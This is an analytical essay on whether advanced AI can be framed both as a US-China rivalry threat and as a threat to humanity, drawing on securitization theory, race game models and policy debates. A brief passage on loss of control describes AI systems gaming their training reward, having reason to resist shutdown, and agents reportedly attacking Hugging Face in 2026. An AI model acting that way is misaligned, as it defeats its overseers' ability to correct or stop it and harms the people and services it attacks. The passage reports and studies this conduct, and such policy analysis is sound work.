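# Can AGI be framed as both a threat from China and a threat to humanity?

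## What are the two framings, and what would it mean for them to coexist?

Politicians, company heads and scholars describe advanced artificial intelligence as a danger in two ways. In the rivalry framing, the danger is that China gains the advantage in AI or, seen from Beijing, that the United States does. In the shared-threat framing, advanced AI endangers all of humanity, whoever builds it. Many people use both framings. According to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026), Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that AI needs "some guardrails" so that it "doesn't run away", and also that the United States must not lose its edge in the global competition. A blended position is a policy, bill, doctrine or statement that relies on both framings. People disagree about whether such positions can last or will eventually turn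 back into plain rivalry.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though there is no agreed test for it. The RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, and Perry World House, a center at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned a set of papers on AGI, and the editors let each writer choose a definition. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) still mostly agreed on a system that does valuable tasks at or above the human level, over a general range of work, with some autonomy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets the bar at the level of the most competent humans.

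Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Rendall and colleagues think it might follow AGI quickly, because AI systems that can do AI research would help build better systems, which would be better still at the research. Nobody knows when, or whether, this will happen. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and say that such estimates have quickly moved earlier in recent years.

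Since 2026 the Trump administration has also used "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Donald Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in November 2026 that the United States was the world leader in superintelligence. Given the administration's usage, he meant the AI industry that already exists.

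Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that there is no clear path to regaining control, which excludes a system that misbehaves until its operator switches it off. People could also cause loss of control deliberately, by releasing AI systems that act on their own.

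Rendall and colleagues trace the danger to how developers train these systems. Developers reward behavior, but the reward is only a stand-in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Even without malice, a system with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist shutdown, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption. Rendall and colleagues argue that current systems already break rules in pursuit of reward, citing the investigations of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They don't claim that catastrophe is certain, and they quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either way.

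A frontier developer is a company (or person) that trains the most advanced models. California defined the term in law with SB 53, enacted in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. This threshold does not directly measure what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that thresholds of this kind also miss improvements that developers can now make by using more computing when a model runs.

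### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

International relations scholars have a theory about claims like these, called securitization theory. Securitizing an issue means presenting it to an audience as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures, which ordinary politics would not allow. E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook introduction, describes a speaker with enough standing for people to listen, a threat, and a referent object, which is the thing under threat. The speaker asks the audience to accept an exceptional measure and usually says that time is short.

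The textbook's clearest example is President François Hollande's declaration that France was at war after the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015. Hollande was the speaker, France and its liberty the referent object, the Islamic State group the threat, and the French public the main audience. France imposed immediate border controls, declared a state of emergency that gave the security forces contested powers, and increased its military strikes in Syria. E-IR counts this as a successful securitization. If the audience had rejected Hollande's claim, it would have been only a "securitizing move". The theorists accept that the group carried out attacks in Europe, and they study how calling the attacks a war made certain responses look necessary.

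The two framings of AI differ mainly in their referent object, the thing said to be in danger. If it is the nation, the threat is a foreign competitor, and the exceptional measure is to outpace that competitor or hold it back. If it is humanity, the threat is the technology, and the measures apply to a country's own companies as much as to foreign ones. Scholars call this second framing macrosecuritization because its referent object is larger than a state.

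Not everyone who calls AI dangerous is securitizing it, though. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* examines twenty-five statements by government agencies, technical and scientific organizations and the media. It finds both threat language, with concrete adversaries and extraordinary measures, and risk language, with prevention through ordinary regulation. It also identifies a tension between treating AI as a national security issue and treating it as a danger to humanity. Twenty-five texts can't show which language persuades people, but they do show that someone who warns of a global danger may be asking only for a safety rule.

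### The two framings side by side

People fear a rival's lead in AI more than a lead in most other technologies because AI might speed up AI research and so widen a small lead. Some strategists think the leader could then find and destroy the other side's nuclear forces. James Fearon, one of the RAND contributors, doubts this because a defender could use decoys and other countermeasures, and an attacker could not rehearse such a strike in the real world. Such doubts have done little to change the politics. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, who put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". On 13 September 2026, when a reporter asked whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way.

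The standard measure in the AI rivalry with China is export controls on chips. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and it applies the rules to foreign firms too. The reasoning is that advanced AI needs enormous computing power, American companies such as Nvidia make the chips that provide it, and Chinese developers without those chips will fall behind.

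People who describe AGI as a shared threat also want restraint at home. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* collects several such warnings from November 2026. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people could lose control of self-improving AI, although his own company is in the race. *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), by jacquesthibs, reports that the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal published a similar warning about human survival the same month.

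| | Rivalry framing | Shared-threat framing |
|---|---|---|
| Who is threatened | The nation, its allies and its political system | People everywhere |
| By what | A rival state that gets ahead in AI | AI that escapes human control, and a race that leaves too little time for safety |
| Remedy | Faster development at home, export controls on chips, light regulation | Safety testing, a slower pace or a pause, agreements between states |
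| Typical speakers | Trump, Sacks, congressional critics of China | Hinton, Sanders, Ansari, AI safety researchers |
| In their words | "whoever wins AI wins" (Trump, 13 September 2026, Associated Press) | "a race that all humanity could lose" (Rendall and colleagues, October 2026) |

The two framings are less separate than they look in a table. In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), Paul Triolo traces part of the case for chip controls to researchers in AI safety circles, who saw computing power as a point where governments could limit anyone's misuse of advanced AI. In his account, the concern narrowed to China around 2021 and 2022, and the sweeping controls followed. Triolo firmly opposes the controls, and this history suits his case. But if he is right, one of the main tools of the rivalry with China began partly as a safety idea.

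### Three things that coexistence could mean

People who argue about whether the two framings can coexist are often answering different questions.

Some people are asking whether both beliefs can logically be true. On the face of it, they can. Rendall and colleagues list being overtaken by a rival, triggering a war and losing control of AI as three dangers of the same race, and they take all of them seriously. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, sees a contradiction in one well-known version, that of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who warns both that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and that AI could escape human control. Bauschard asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh manufacturing, alliances and every other source of national strength, we should assume that the United States will still control it. This is a good objection to the idea that winning brings safety,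 but it doesn't show that fearing both things is unreasonable.

The two framings are harder to combine in strategy, because two true beliefs can call for incompatible actions. Some measures serve both, such as securing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, considers securing them the most critical step in keeping the American advantage, and SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights as part of their plans against catastrophic risk. The framings conflict over pace. Extra months of testing reduce a country's lead, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this trade-off as sharpest when a government believes that other countries are not taking comparable precautions. Export controls could help or hinder a slowdown. Amodei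 wants the largest possible lead, to give democracies room to slow down. Triolo thinks the controls have blocked the international safety rules that any slowdown would need, since no such rules can work without China.

The two framings can coexist much more easily in politics. A politician can voice both fears without reconciling them, and members of a coalition can back the same bill for different reasons. At the November 2026 summit, Trump said of superintelligence that "we have to be very careful", and in the same remarks he rejected any "globalist regulation". The next day he spoke of "joint guardrails" with China. These remarks don't show whether American policy combines the two threats.

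The two framings can coexist in one of these three senses but not in another. A person may consistently believe both even if no single strategy addresses both threats, and a confused doctrine can last a long time in politics.

### Three tests for a blended position

Because the words are cheap, it helps to put the same questions to every blended position:

1. Do both threats shape the measures, or only the words?
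2. Which threat yields when the measures conflict?
3. Does the blend outlast a shock, such as a new model, a new government or a trade dispute?

One way to apply the first question is to imagine that the speaker had never mentioned one of the two threats. If the measures would be the same, that threat didn't shape them. SB 53 does well on the threat to humanity. It lists loss of control as a risk, and it requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Rivalry plays little part in the law. The legislature's findings open with the statement that California leads the world in AI, but the reporting duties would make just as much sense if it didn't.

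To tell whether the two framings conflict, we need cases where caution has a downside. When Amodei called for the industry to slow down in September 2026, he was unusually explicit that the rivalry with China limits caution. He wrote that democracies can slow by no more than their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, reports asking people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead first how large it would need to be. None of them gave a clear answer. These were conversations on one trip, not a survey. But if no lead ever counts as large enough, competition with China will always take priority over the threat to humanity, without anyone having decided that it should.

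The best-known shock came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to rival the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. The chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Qian thinks many Americans still see Chinese AI as they did then, even though evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind; 80,000 Hours puts the gap at about six and a half months. A shock could also have the opposite effect. A serious accident with an AI system would presumably make loss of control harder to ignore, at least for a while.

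### Stability or collapse

Some expect blended positions to last because rivalry gives states a reason to want rules. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make a version of this argument in the RAND collection. They think traditional arms control won't work for AI, because military and civilian systems are often functionally identical and inspectors would have to see too many secrets. But rivals share an interest in being able to tell the two apart, so Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce common standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware for military AI. Companies would join for government contracts and access to markets. The scheme doesn't require rivals to trust each other or stop competing. Rendall and colleagues worry about the race, but they also give a reason for optimism. A superintelligence that escaped control could end up dominating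 every state, including the one that built it. Governments that believed this would have a selfish motive for caution.

Others expect the combined framing to collapse. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the mechanism most directly. Once policymakers treat AI leadership as a matter of national security, they see a yes-or-no question of national survival instead of a choice among several legitimate policies, and regulation looks like surrender. In Werner's account, AI companies moved within about two years from promising benefits for all of humanity to warning about China, partly because competition with China was the one message that reliably won support from both American parties. She also describes a loop in which Western restrictions lead Beijing to speed up, which then justifies further restrictions. In such a loop, people who warn of a shared threat struggle to be heard,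 because every proposal for restraint looks like a concession to the other side.

The two camps differ partly over how officials will respond to loss of control, a less concrete danger than a rival state. A rival can be identified and its models tested, while loss of control in its catastrophic form hasn't happened. Optimists expect that incidents and better evidence will make the danger concrete enough to act on. Pessimists expect officials to treat it as part of the race, and Trump's remarks in September 2026 are an example of how that could happen. According to the Associated Press, he accepted that some regulation was necessary but offered no specifics, and he said that winning would help address the risks. If the pessimists are right, leaders may keep mentioning loss of control for years without accepting any delay because of it.

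## Is it consistent to race China and fear losing control of AI?

It can be consistent to race China while fearing loss of control of AI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) imagine a United States that is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one instead, an outcome it considers just as bad. A government that cares above all about its own survival will go ahead because that risk is smaller, even though it believes superintelligence endangers humanity.

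Katzke and Futerman oppose such a race, so they have to answer this example. The example's weak point is that it treats China's 20 percent as fixed. Chinese leaders may be making the same calculation about the United States, so each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A small game illustrates this.

### A game with two dangers

Two states each choose whether to race toward superintelligence or to restrain themselves. A state that wins and keeps control gains 10, and its rival loses 10. If people lose control of the system, each state loses 100, whoever built it. If both restrain themselves, each gets 0. If both race, they are equally likely to win, while a lone racer wins unless it loses control. These numbers are invented, and only their proportions matter.

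Let p be the chance of losing control of AI if both states race, and q the chance if only one does. If both race, the gain from winning and the loss from being beaten cancel out on average, so each state expects −100p. If only one races, it expects 10(1 − q) − 100q. The other expects −10(1 − q) − 100q, because it loses the race and also faces any disaster its rival causes.

| p | q | Both race | Lone racer | Lone restrainer | Both restrain | Result |
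|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02 | −5 | 7.8 | −11.8 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | −15 | −1 | −19 | 0 | Assurance game |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | −20 | −1 | −19 | 0 | Restraint is always better |

With the smallest risks, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 7.8 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −5 instead of −11.8 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get −5, though both would prefer 0. Their entire loss comes from the danger of losing control, but that danger changes neither state's decision.

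When p is 0.15 and q is 0.10, racing alone now has a negative value, so a state that expects its rival to hold back does better to hold back too. If it expects the rival to race, it does better to race, since −15 is better than −19. Game theorists call this an assurance game or trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, and a government with the same fears could reasonably end up in either.

If p rises to 0.20, restraint is the better choice even against a rival that races. Joining the race adds ten percentage points of risk, which is a loss of 10, while avoiding a near-certain defeat is worth only 9.

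Racing alone is no longer worthwhile once q passes 1/11, or about 9 percent. That threshold depends heavily on how much worse loss of control is than a rival's victory. If losing control counted as a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would be about 1 percent. If it counted as a loss of only 10, no worse than a Chinese victory, the threshold would be 50 percent. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about racing. The physicist Arthur Compton, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, took an extreme position when scientists considered whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere. He thought slavery under the Nazis was preferable to any chance of ending humanity. Rendall and colleagues cite a warning about the opposite extreme, that officials might repeat the Cold War logic of "better dead than Red" and tolerate a double-digit risk of losing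 control rather than fall behind.

The game leaves out a lot. Its players choose once and simultaneously, and they can't slow down a little or change their minds. Each state is a single actor, with no competing companies or elections. Restraint has no downside, although in reality it would delay whatever good superintelligence could do. The loser never goes on to build its own system, and the game doesn't include war.

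The most important simplification is probably that both states believe the same numbers. If China's leaders regarded loss of control as science fiction, they would race in every row of the table, and an American government that feared a 15 percent risk would do best to race as well. Its position would be consistent, and both countries would get −15.

### What the race models add

The worry that a race erodes safety is older than the present rivalry. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models it formally. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how careful to be. Caution slows a team down, but the winner's level of caution determines how likely a disaster is. A reckless team can therefore beat a careful one, which gives the careful one a reason to cut corners too. In the model, the danger grows with the number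 of teams and their hostility to each other. It also grows when teams know more about each other's progress, since a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to take more risk.

In that model, a disaster could never cost a team more than it would have gained by winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this limit. Two states either pause or race, and a racer that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The cost of that catastrophe, C, is measured relative to the value of a safe win. The formulas give two thresholds for C when the states are equally capable, the winner takes all, and there is little uncertainty about the technology. Each state will pause if the other does once C passes about 1.6, and will pause even if the other races once C passes about 8.9. Between these thresholds the states are in an assurance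 game, in which each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. The stakes of the simple game convert to a C of 4.5, which falls in this range, so the two models agree that a 15 percent risk produces an assurance game.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest, and they think the conditions for one may be closer than people assume. The mathematics behind the first claim is sound, but the model favors pausing. In it, a state that pauses can still win the race, though more slowly, and if it wins, it runs no risk. The 15 percent figure is a judgment drawn from surveys. In one of them, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes such as human extinction. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns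 for a prohibition on superintelligence. The second claim rests mostly on open letters, opinion polls and the government safety institutes of 2023 and 2024. These show that concern was growing then, but they are weak evidence about what a government would give up.

Katzke and Futerman use the assumptions of people who want to race to argue against racing. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. If so, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack it before it is finished. An advantage that large would probably require AI to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. A weapon that could overpower every foreign army would also give the few people in charge of it power over their own country, which could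 end the democracy the project was meant to defend.

Under this argument, advocates of racing can say that superintelligence wouldn't give the winner a decisive advantage, but then coming second is survivable and there is less reason to hurry. If they think it would, they have to accept that the race is far more dangerous than they had acknowledged. The argument doesn't apply to someone who only wants a general technological lead, which Katzke and Futerman agree doesn't require a race to superintelligence.

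Katzke and Futerman go further and claim that if the dangers are "non-negligible", both countries would prefer that nobody build it, and each would hold back if it believed the other would. This doesn't follow, because risks of 5 and 2 percent are not negligible, yet they still produce a prisoner's dilemma in the simple game. The game becomes a trust dilemma only if the dangers of racing while the other country holds back outweigh the prize. Katzke and Futerman count war and domestic tyranny among those dangers as well as loss of control, which makes this more plausible, but they still need an argument that the dangers are large enough.

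The size of the payoffs also determines how much trust the two sides need. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2 and restraint alone 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that the other will. They infer that verification (checking whether a rival keeps an agreement) could be far from perfect and still be enough. In the assurance game in the table, the same calculation gives a threshold of 80 percent. Both games are trust dilemmas, but restraint could survive deep suspicion only in the first.

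Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, reach a similar view of the race with fewer assumptions about how rational states are. They doubt that a government would start a war over superintelligence while it remains theoretical, because policymakers are likely to dismiss it as fantasy. The same complacency makes them underrate the risk of losing control. They also note that nobody can count AI capabilities as one counts missiles, so that each side could enter a crisis believing it was stronger. (Leonard Dung is an author of this paper and of the one by Roussel and colleagues, so the two aren't fully independent.)

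### The case that a lead buys time

The best argument for combining the two fears is that a country far enough ahead can be careful without falling behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in June 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the United States "cash in" some of its advantage to get safety right, for example by devoting extra work to alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend). The United States could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. Amodei relies on the same argument.

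Fist, Khan and colleagues made the most detailed case that a lead over China would give the US time to reduce the risks of AI, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026). They estimate that American companies have about ten times as much computing power for AI as Chinese ones, and that this puts American models about eight months ahead. They think the lead could grow to more than two years. Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment would add "several months". Stopping distillation, in which Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones, would add about seven more, according to an industry estimate. Better protection of model weights would keep China from erasing the gain by stealing them. They would use the extra time to manage the risks of AI systems that automate AI research and to make society more resilient. The lead would also strengthen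 the American position in any negotiation.

One strength of the argument is that it doesn't depend on trusting Beijing. It also explains why a person who fears loss of control might support export controls, which fits Triolo's account of their origins. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* names Jason Matheny, who had researched threats to human existence at Oxford, among those who laid the groundwork for the 2022 controls.

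The model by Roussel and colleagues supports it up to a point. If the leader is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time when both countries make the same choice, it pauses in their model once C passes about 1.4, even if its rival keeps racing. The country behind won't pause until C passes about 3.6, even if the leader already has. A big lead therefore makes a pause stable when both governments are very frightened. If they are only moderately frightened, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

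### How long is the lead, and who would spend it?

Most estimates put the current American lead at six to nine months. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, emphasizes how quickly such leads vanish. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Those figures, from 2025, compare scores, and a country can be close in scores and still months behind, but they support Abiri's point that nobody should count on a lead lasting.

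The two-year figure is at the optimistic end. Eight months plus seven from stopping distillation makes fifteen, so chip controls and other measures would have to add at least nine more. Some of the obstacles are American policies. Fist and colleagues calculate that the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but that the advantage shrinks to ten times in practice because Washington has approved some chip sales, failed to stop smuggling, not enforced its rules on foreign chip factories and let Chinese companies rent American chips through cloud services. The White House says Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, the best Chinese model at the time, on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

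Even a real lead gives less time than its length suggests. Fist and colleagues expected Chinese organizations to have models as capable as Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, by the end of 2026. That left the United States about four months to prepare its defenses. The lead had begun when Anthropic built the model, well before most defenders could act.

Espionage could shorten the time further. Katzke and Futerman note that even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. They argue that the lead disappears if spies can steal the weights, and that otherwise a frightened rival has only sabotage or attack left. Theories of deterrence by sabotage start from this second possibility.

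Timing is also a problem, because a lead is most valuable just before the dangerous system arrives, and nobody knows when that will be. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warns that the United States and its allies have limited time to secure their position. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a reply from a newsletter on Chinese AI, points out that Amodei had earlier expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and asks why the date moved to 2028. If the date keeps moving, a government that saves its lead for the right moment may never use any of it.

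The US would also have to choose to use its lead for safety. Aschenbrenner assumed that Washington would care about a safety regime once it was ahead. Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration has announced a goal of global AI dominance while showing little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. They add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home. Nobody Qian spoke to in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough, which suggests that the problem would outlast one administration.

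Fist and colleagues do describe a way to use the time that a lead would provide. The government would define thresholds for dangerous automated research, and if a company crossed one, incentives would move people and computing power toward safety work or toward spreading existing AI. But those thresholds don't exist yet, and Fist and colleagues say the government lacks the institutions to run such a scheme. They also aren't certain that its benefits would outweigh its costs. Their plan for extending the lead is much further along. Seven of their 23 recommendations are about it, and some of those are already bills in Congress.

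### Does pursuing a lead speed up the rival?

Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, and that the United States could provoke it into doing so. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American sources have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. By contrast, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, has pointed to an announcement by Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, of a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. One company's plans don't prove that China has a national strategy, but a race could still be dangerous without one.

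If Werner is right that restrictions spur Beijing on, any estimate of how many months tighter controls would add should allow for that reaction. In the assurance version of the simple game, with p at 0.15 and q at 0.10, mutual restraint is stable. Suppose a lead gives the United States time for more safety work, which cuts the risk of its racing alone to 0.08. Racing alone is then worth 1.2 to the United States, so it will race whatever China does. China, with even odds, expects −15 from racing and −17.2 from standing aside, so it races too. The extra safety work therefore makes mutual restraint unstable and lowers both countries' expected payoffs from 0 to −15.

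A defender of the lead argument could fairly answer that the odds wouldn't be even, because the United States would be ahead. In the game, China does better to stand aside once its chance of winning a two-way race falls below about 37 percent, and the United States then races alone at the lower risk. The strategy therefore depends on whether the United States can build a large enough lead, and on whether Chinese leaders fear loss of control enough to be deterred. If they don't, they will race at any odds. An eight-month lead that China believes it can close seems large enough to alarm Beijing but too small to make it give up.

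### When the race argument defeats regulation

Abiri accepts that AI raises real national security problems, but he criticizes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice," the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China, but the ban never became law.

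According to Abiri, the case for weakening AI rules to win the race assumes that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules substantially slow innovation, and that the speed makes the country safer overall. He rejects all three assumptions. He argues that capabilities spread within months, so a country permanently gives up its safeguards for a brief advantage. Companies report that well-designed rules can streamline their work, and investors like clarity. In the short run, weak rules help hostile states spread disinformation, and later they make it easier for small groups to build biological weapons. With AGI, they remove the tools a government would need to keep control.

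His argument about the burden of rules is the weakest. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, and his example is the car industry, where emissions standards helped create Tesla and BYD. A carmaker can keep selling cars while it spends a year meeting a standard, but an AI company that holds back its best model for a year of testing might fall behind a rival, which is the kind of delay the race argument is about. But many safety rules, such as those on reporting incidents or protecting weights, take far less than a year to meet.

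People who fear both a Chinese victory and a loss of control have their own reason to reject the Regulation Sacrifice. In the simple game, if removing safeguards raises p from 0.15 to 0.20, each racer's payoff falls by 5, half the value of winning, and racing becomes a mistake even against a rival that races. People with both fears could consistently support export controls and a fast national program, but they would also want strict safety rules on that program, even at some loss of speed.

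## Can a national threat and a threat to humanity be joined in one security story?

A politician who presents AI as both a national threat and a threat to humanity usually ranks the two, even if unintentionally. Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, who developed securitization theory, give the best-known account of such rankings in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009). They try to explain why fears for the nation usually prevail over fears for humanity, and what happens when a larger fear does take hold.

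### How a large fear organizes smaller ones

Buzan and Wæver place referent objects on a scale, with individuals at the bottom, states and nations in the middle, and civilizations and humanity at the top. Most securitization happens in the middle because states can easily present each other as threats, and because speakers struggle to find an audience for claims about individuals or the whole world. A president who warns about a foreign army can point to an enemy and address a public that already thinks of itself as a group. Someone who warns on behalf of humanity has neither, and no world government exists to act on the warning.

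Fears that extend beyond one country do sometimes take hold, and the Cold War is the standard example. American leaders said they were defending the free world and Soviet leaders said they were defending socialism, so each claimed to protect far more than their own country. Other governments then fitted their own conflicts into the larger one. France and West Germany became allies against the Soviet Union after three Franco-German wars in seventy years, while the civil war in Korea drew in armies from both camps. A macrosecuritization can therefore calm one local conflict and inflame another, depending on whether the parties are on the same side.

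A security constellation is a set of linked fears. In *Afterword* (2017), Wæver describes one in the Arctic, where worldwide alarm about climate change gave Indigenous organizations a stronger voice abroad. The alarm also encouraged talk of rivalry between states, because melting ice would open sea lanes and uncover minerals. Wæver doubts that a scramble for the Arctic is coming, but his example shows that a danger to everyone can strengthen a rivalry even when nobody denies the danger. Superintelligence could work the same way, since people who think it will be more powerful have more reason to fear a rival's version.

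Buzan and Wæver compare macrosecuritizations by how large a group the speaker claims to defend, how many other issues the threat absorbs, and how widely audiences accept it. The beliefs behind a macrosecuritization also matter. Liberalism and communism are inclusive universalisms, which promise everyone a better life, so outsiders can join. An exclusive universalism, such as fascism, claims one group is superior and offers outsiders little. Buzan and Wæver add that liberal democracies readily recognize each other as similar, while each communist state tends to regard itself as the only true one. This would help explain why the Western alliance outlasted the one between Moscow and Beijing.

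After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States tried to build another macrosecuritization around terrorism. Russia described its war in Chechnya as part of the same struggle, and China did the same with its campaign against Uyghur separatists. This gave both governments some cover for conflicts they already had. In *Will the 'global war on terrorism' be the new Cold War?*, Buzan (2006) asked whether the war on terrorism could organize world politics as the Cold War had. It did not take on that role. Several allies broke with Washington over Iraq, and by 2018 the Pentagon's strategy ranked competition between states above terrorism. Governments that join a global fight against dangerous AI could likewise use it mainly against existing enemies.

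### Which threat is on top?

A government that believes AI threatens both the nation and humanity can rank either threat first. In a humanity-first story, the greatest danger is losing control of AI, so countries may compete only within limits that prevent it. In a rivalry-first story, the greatest danger is the rival, and the threat to humanity becomes another reason to win. The United States might argue, for example, that it must build AGI first because a careless China could lose control of it.

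Rivalry-first stories win support more easily because they keep the familiar enemy and audience and require only effort from the speaker's own side. They can be sincere, since someone might believe that a lead would give more time for safety work.

Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, *Situational Awareness*, is a good test because its short summary fits either a story about a national threat or one about a threat to humanity. The essay reduces his position, "AGI Realism", to three claims. The table gives both readings of each claim, and its last row adds a situation that the claims don't cover.

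| Claim or situation | Humanity-first reading | Rivalry-first reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence is a matter of national security" | No nation is safe if people lose control of AI, so governments must take charge of it | A rival that builds it first could overpower the United States |
| "America must lead" | A lead gives time for caution, and the country should give it up if chasing it makes disaster likelier | Keeping the lead is the goal |
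| "We must not screw it up" | A project stops if its builders can't show that they control the system | Engineers make the system as safe as they can without losing the race |
| China offers a halt that inspectors can check | The United States accepts | The United States refuses unless it expects to lose |

Aschenbrenner's longer text points to the rivalry-first reading. He dismissed pauses as "clearly not the way". But he also wanted a lead of one to two years, partly so that the United States could spend an extra six months on alignment during the most dangerous stretch. Loss of control therefore shapes his plan, which passes the first of the three tests for a blended position. The second test is which threat takes priority when the measures against them conflict. In his plan, the national threat comes first until the lead is secure, and what would happen after that is a guess.

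Buzan thinks the present rivalry is less universal than the first Cold War. In Kot's interview, *Barry Buzan*, he says the great powers now mostly want to secure their own spheres, and China has little interest in exporting its civilization. He considers this less dangerous and perhaps more open to negotiation. He also thinks no great power wants responsibility for the world, so collective problems are badly under-managed. If he is right, a story about beating China will attract fewer allies than the defense of the free world did, but a humanity-first story would have no powerful backer.

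### Sears on why great powers fail to act

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, examined whether history favors one ranking over the other. In his dissertation, defended at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier 2023), he asked why states don't do more about dangers that could end civilization. He looked at ten attempts to have something, such as nuclear weapons, the ozone hole, climate change or AI, treated as a threat to all of humanity. He studied three in detail: the control of atomic energy in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and AI since 2014.

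In Sears's account, the great powers decide the outcome because no world authority can act for humanity. They are both the speakers who count and the audience that others need to persuade. Their leaders hear two competing stories. Humanity securitization, his term for the shared-threat framing, favors mutual restraint, while national securitization, the rivalry framing, favors military strength and deterrence. The great powers may agree on strong measures if humanity securitization prevails among them, but if national securitization prevails, each fears the others more than it fears the technology. Sears calls the result macrosecuritization failure, in which credible people warn of a danger to humanity and offer a way out, but states do too little to remove the danger.

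Which story prevails depends partly on whether the distribution of power among states is stable, on the power and interests of the domestic groups that try to persuade the government, and on what leaders believe about the threats. For AI, at least the first two seem to favor the story of a national threat over that of a threat to humanity. China has been trying to close the gap with the United States, and the companies with the best access to officials make money from building AI faster.

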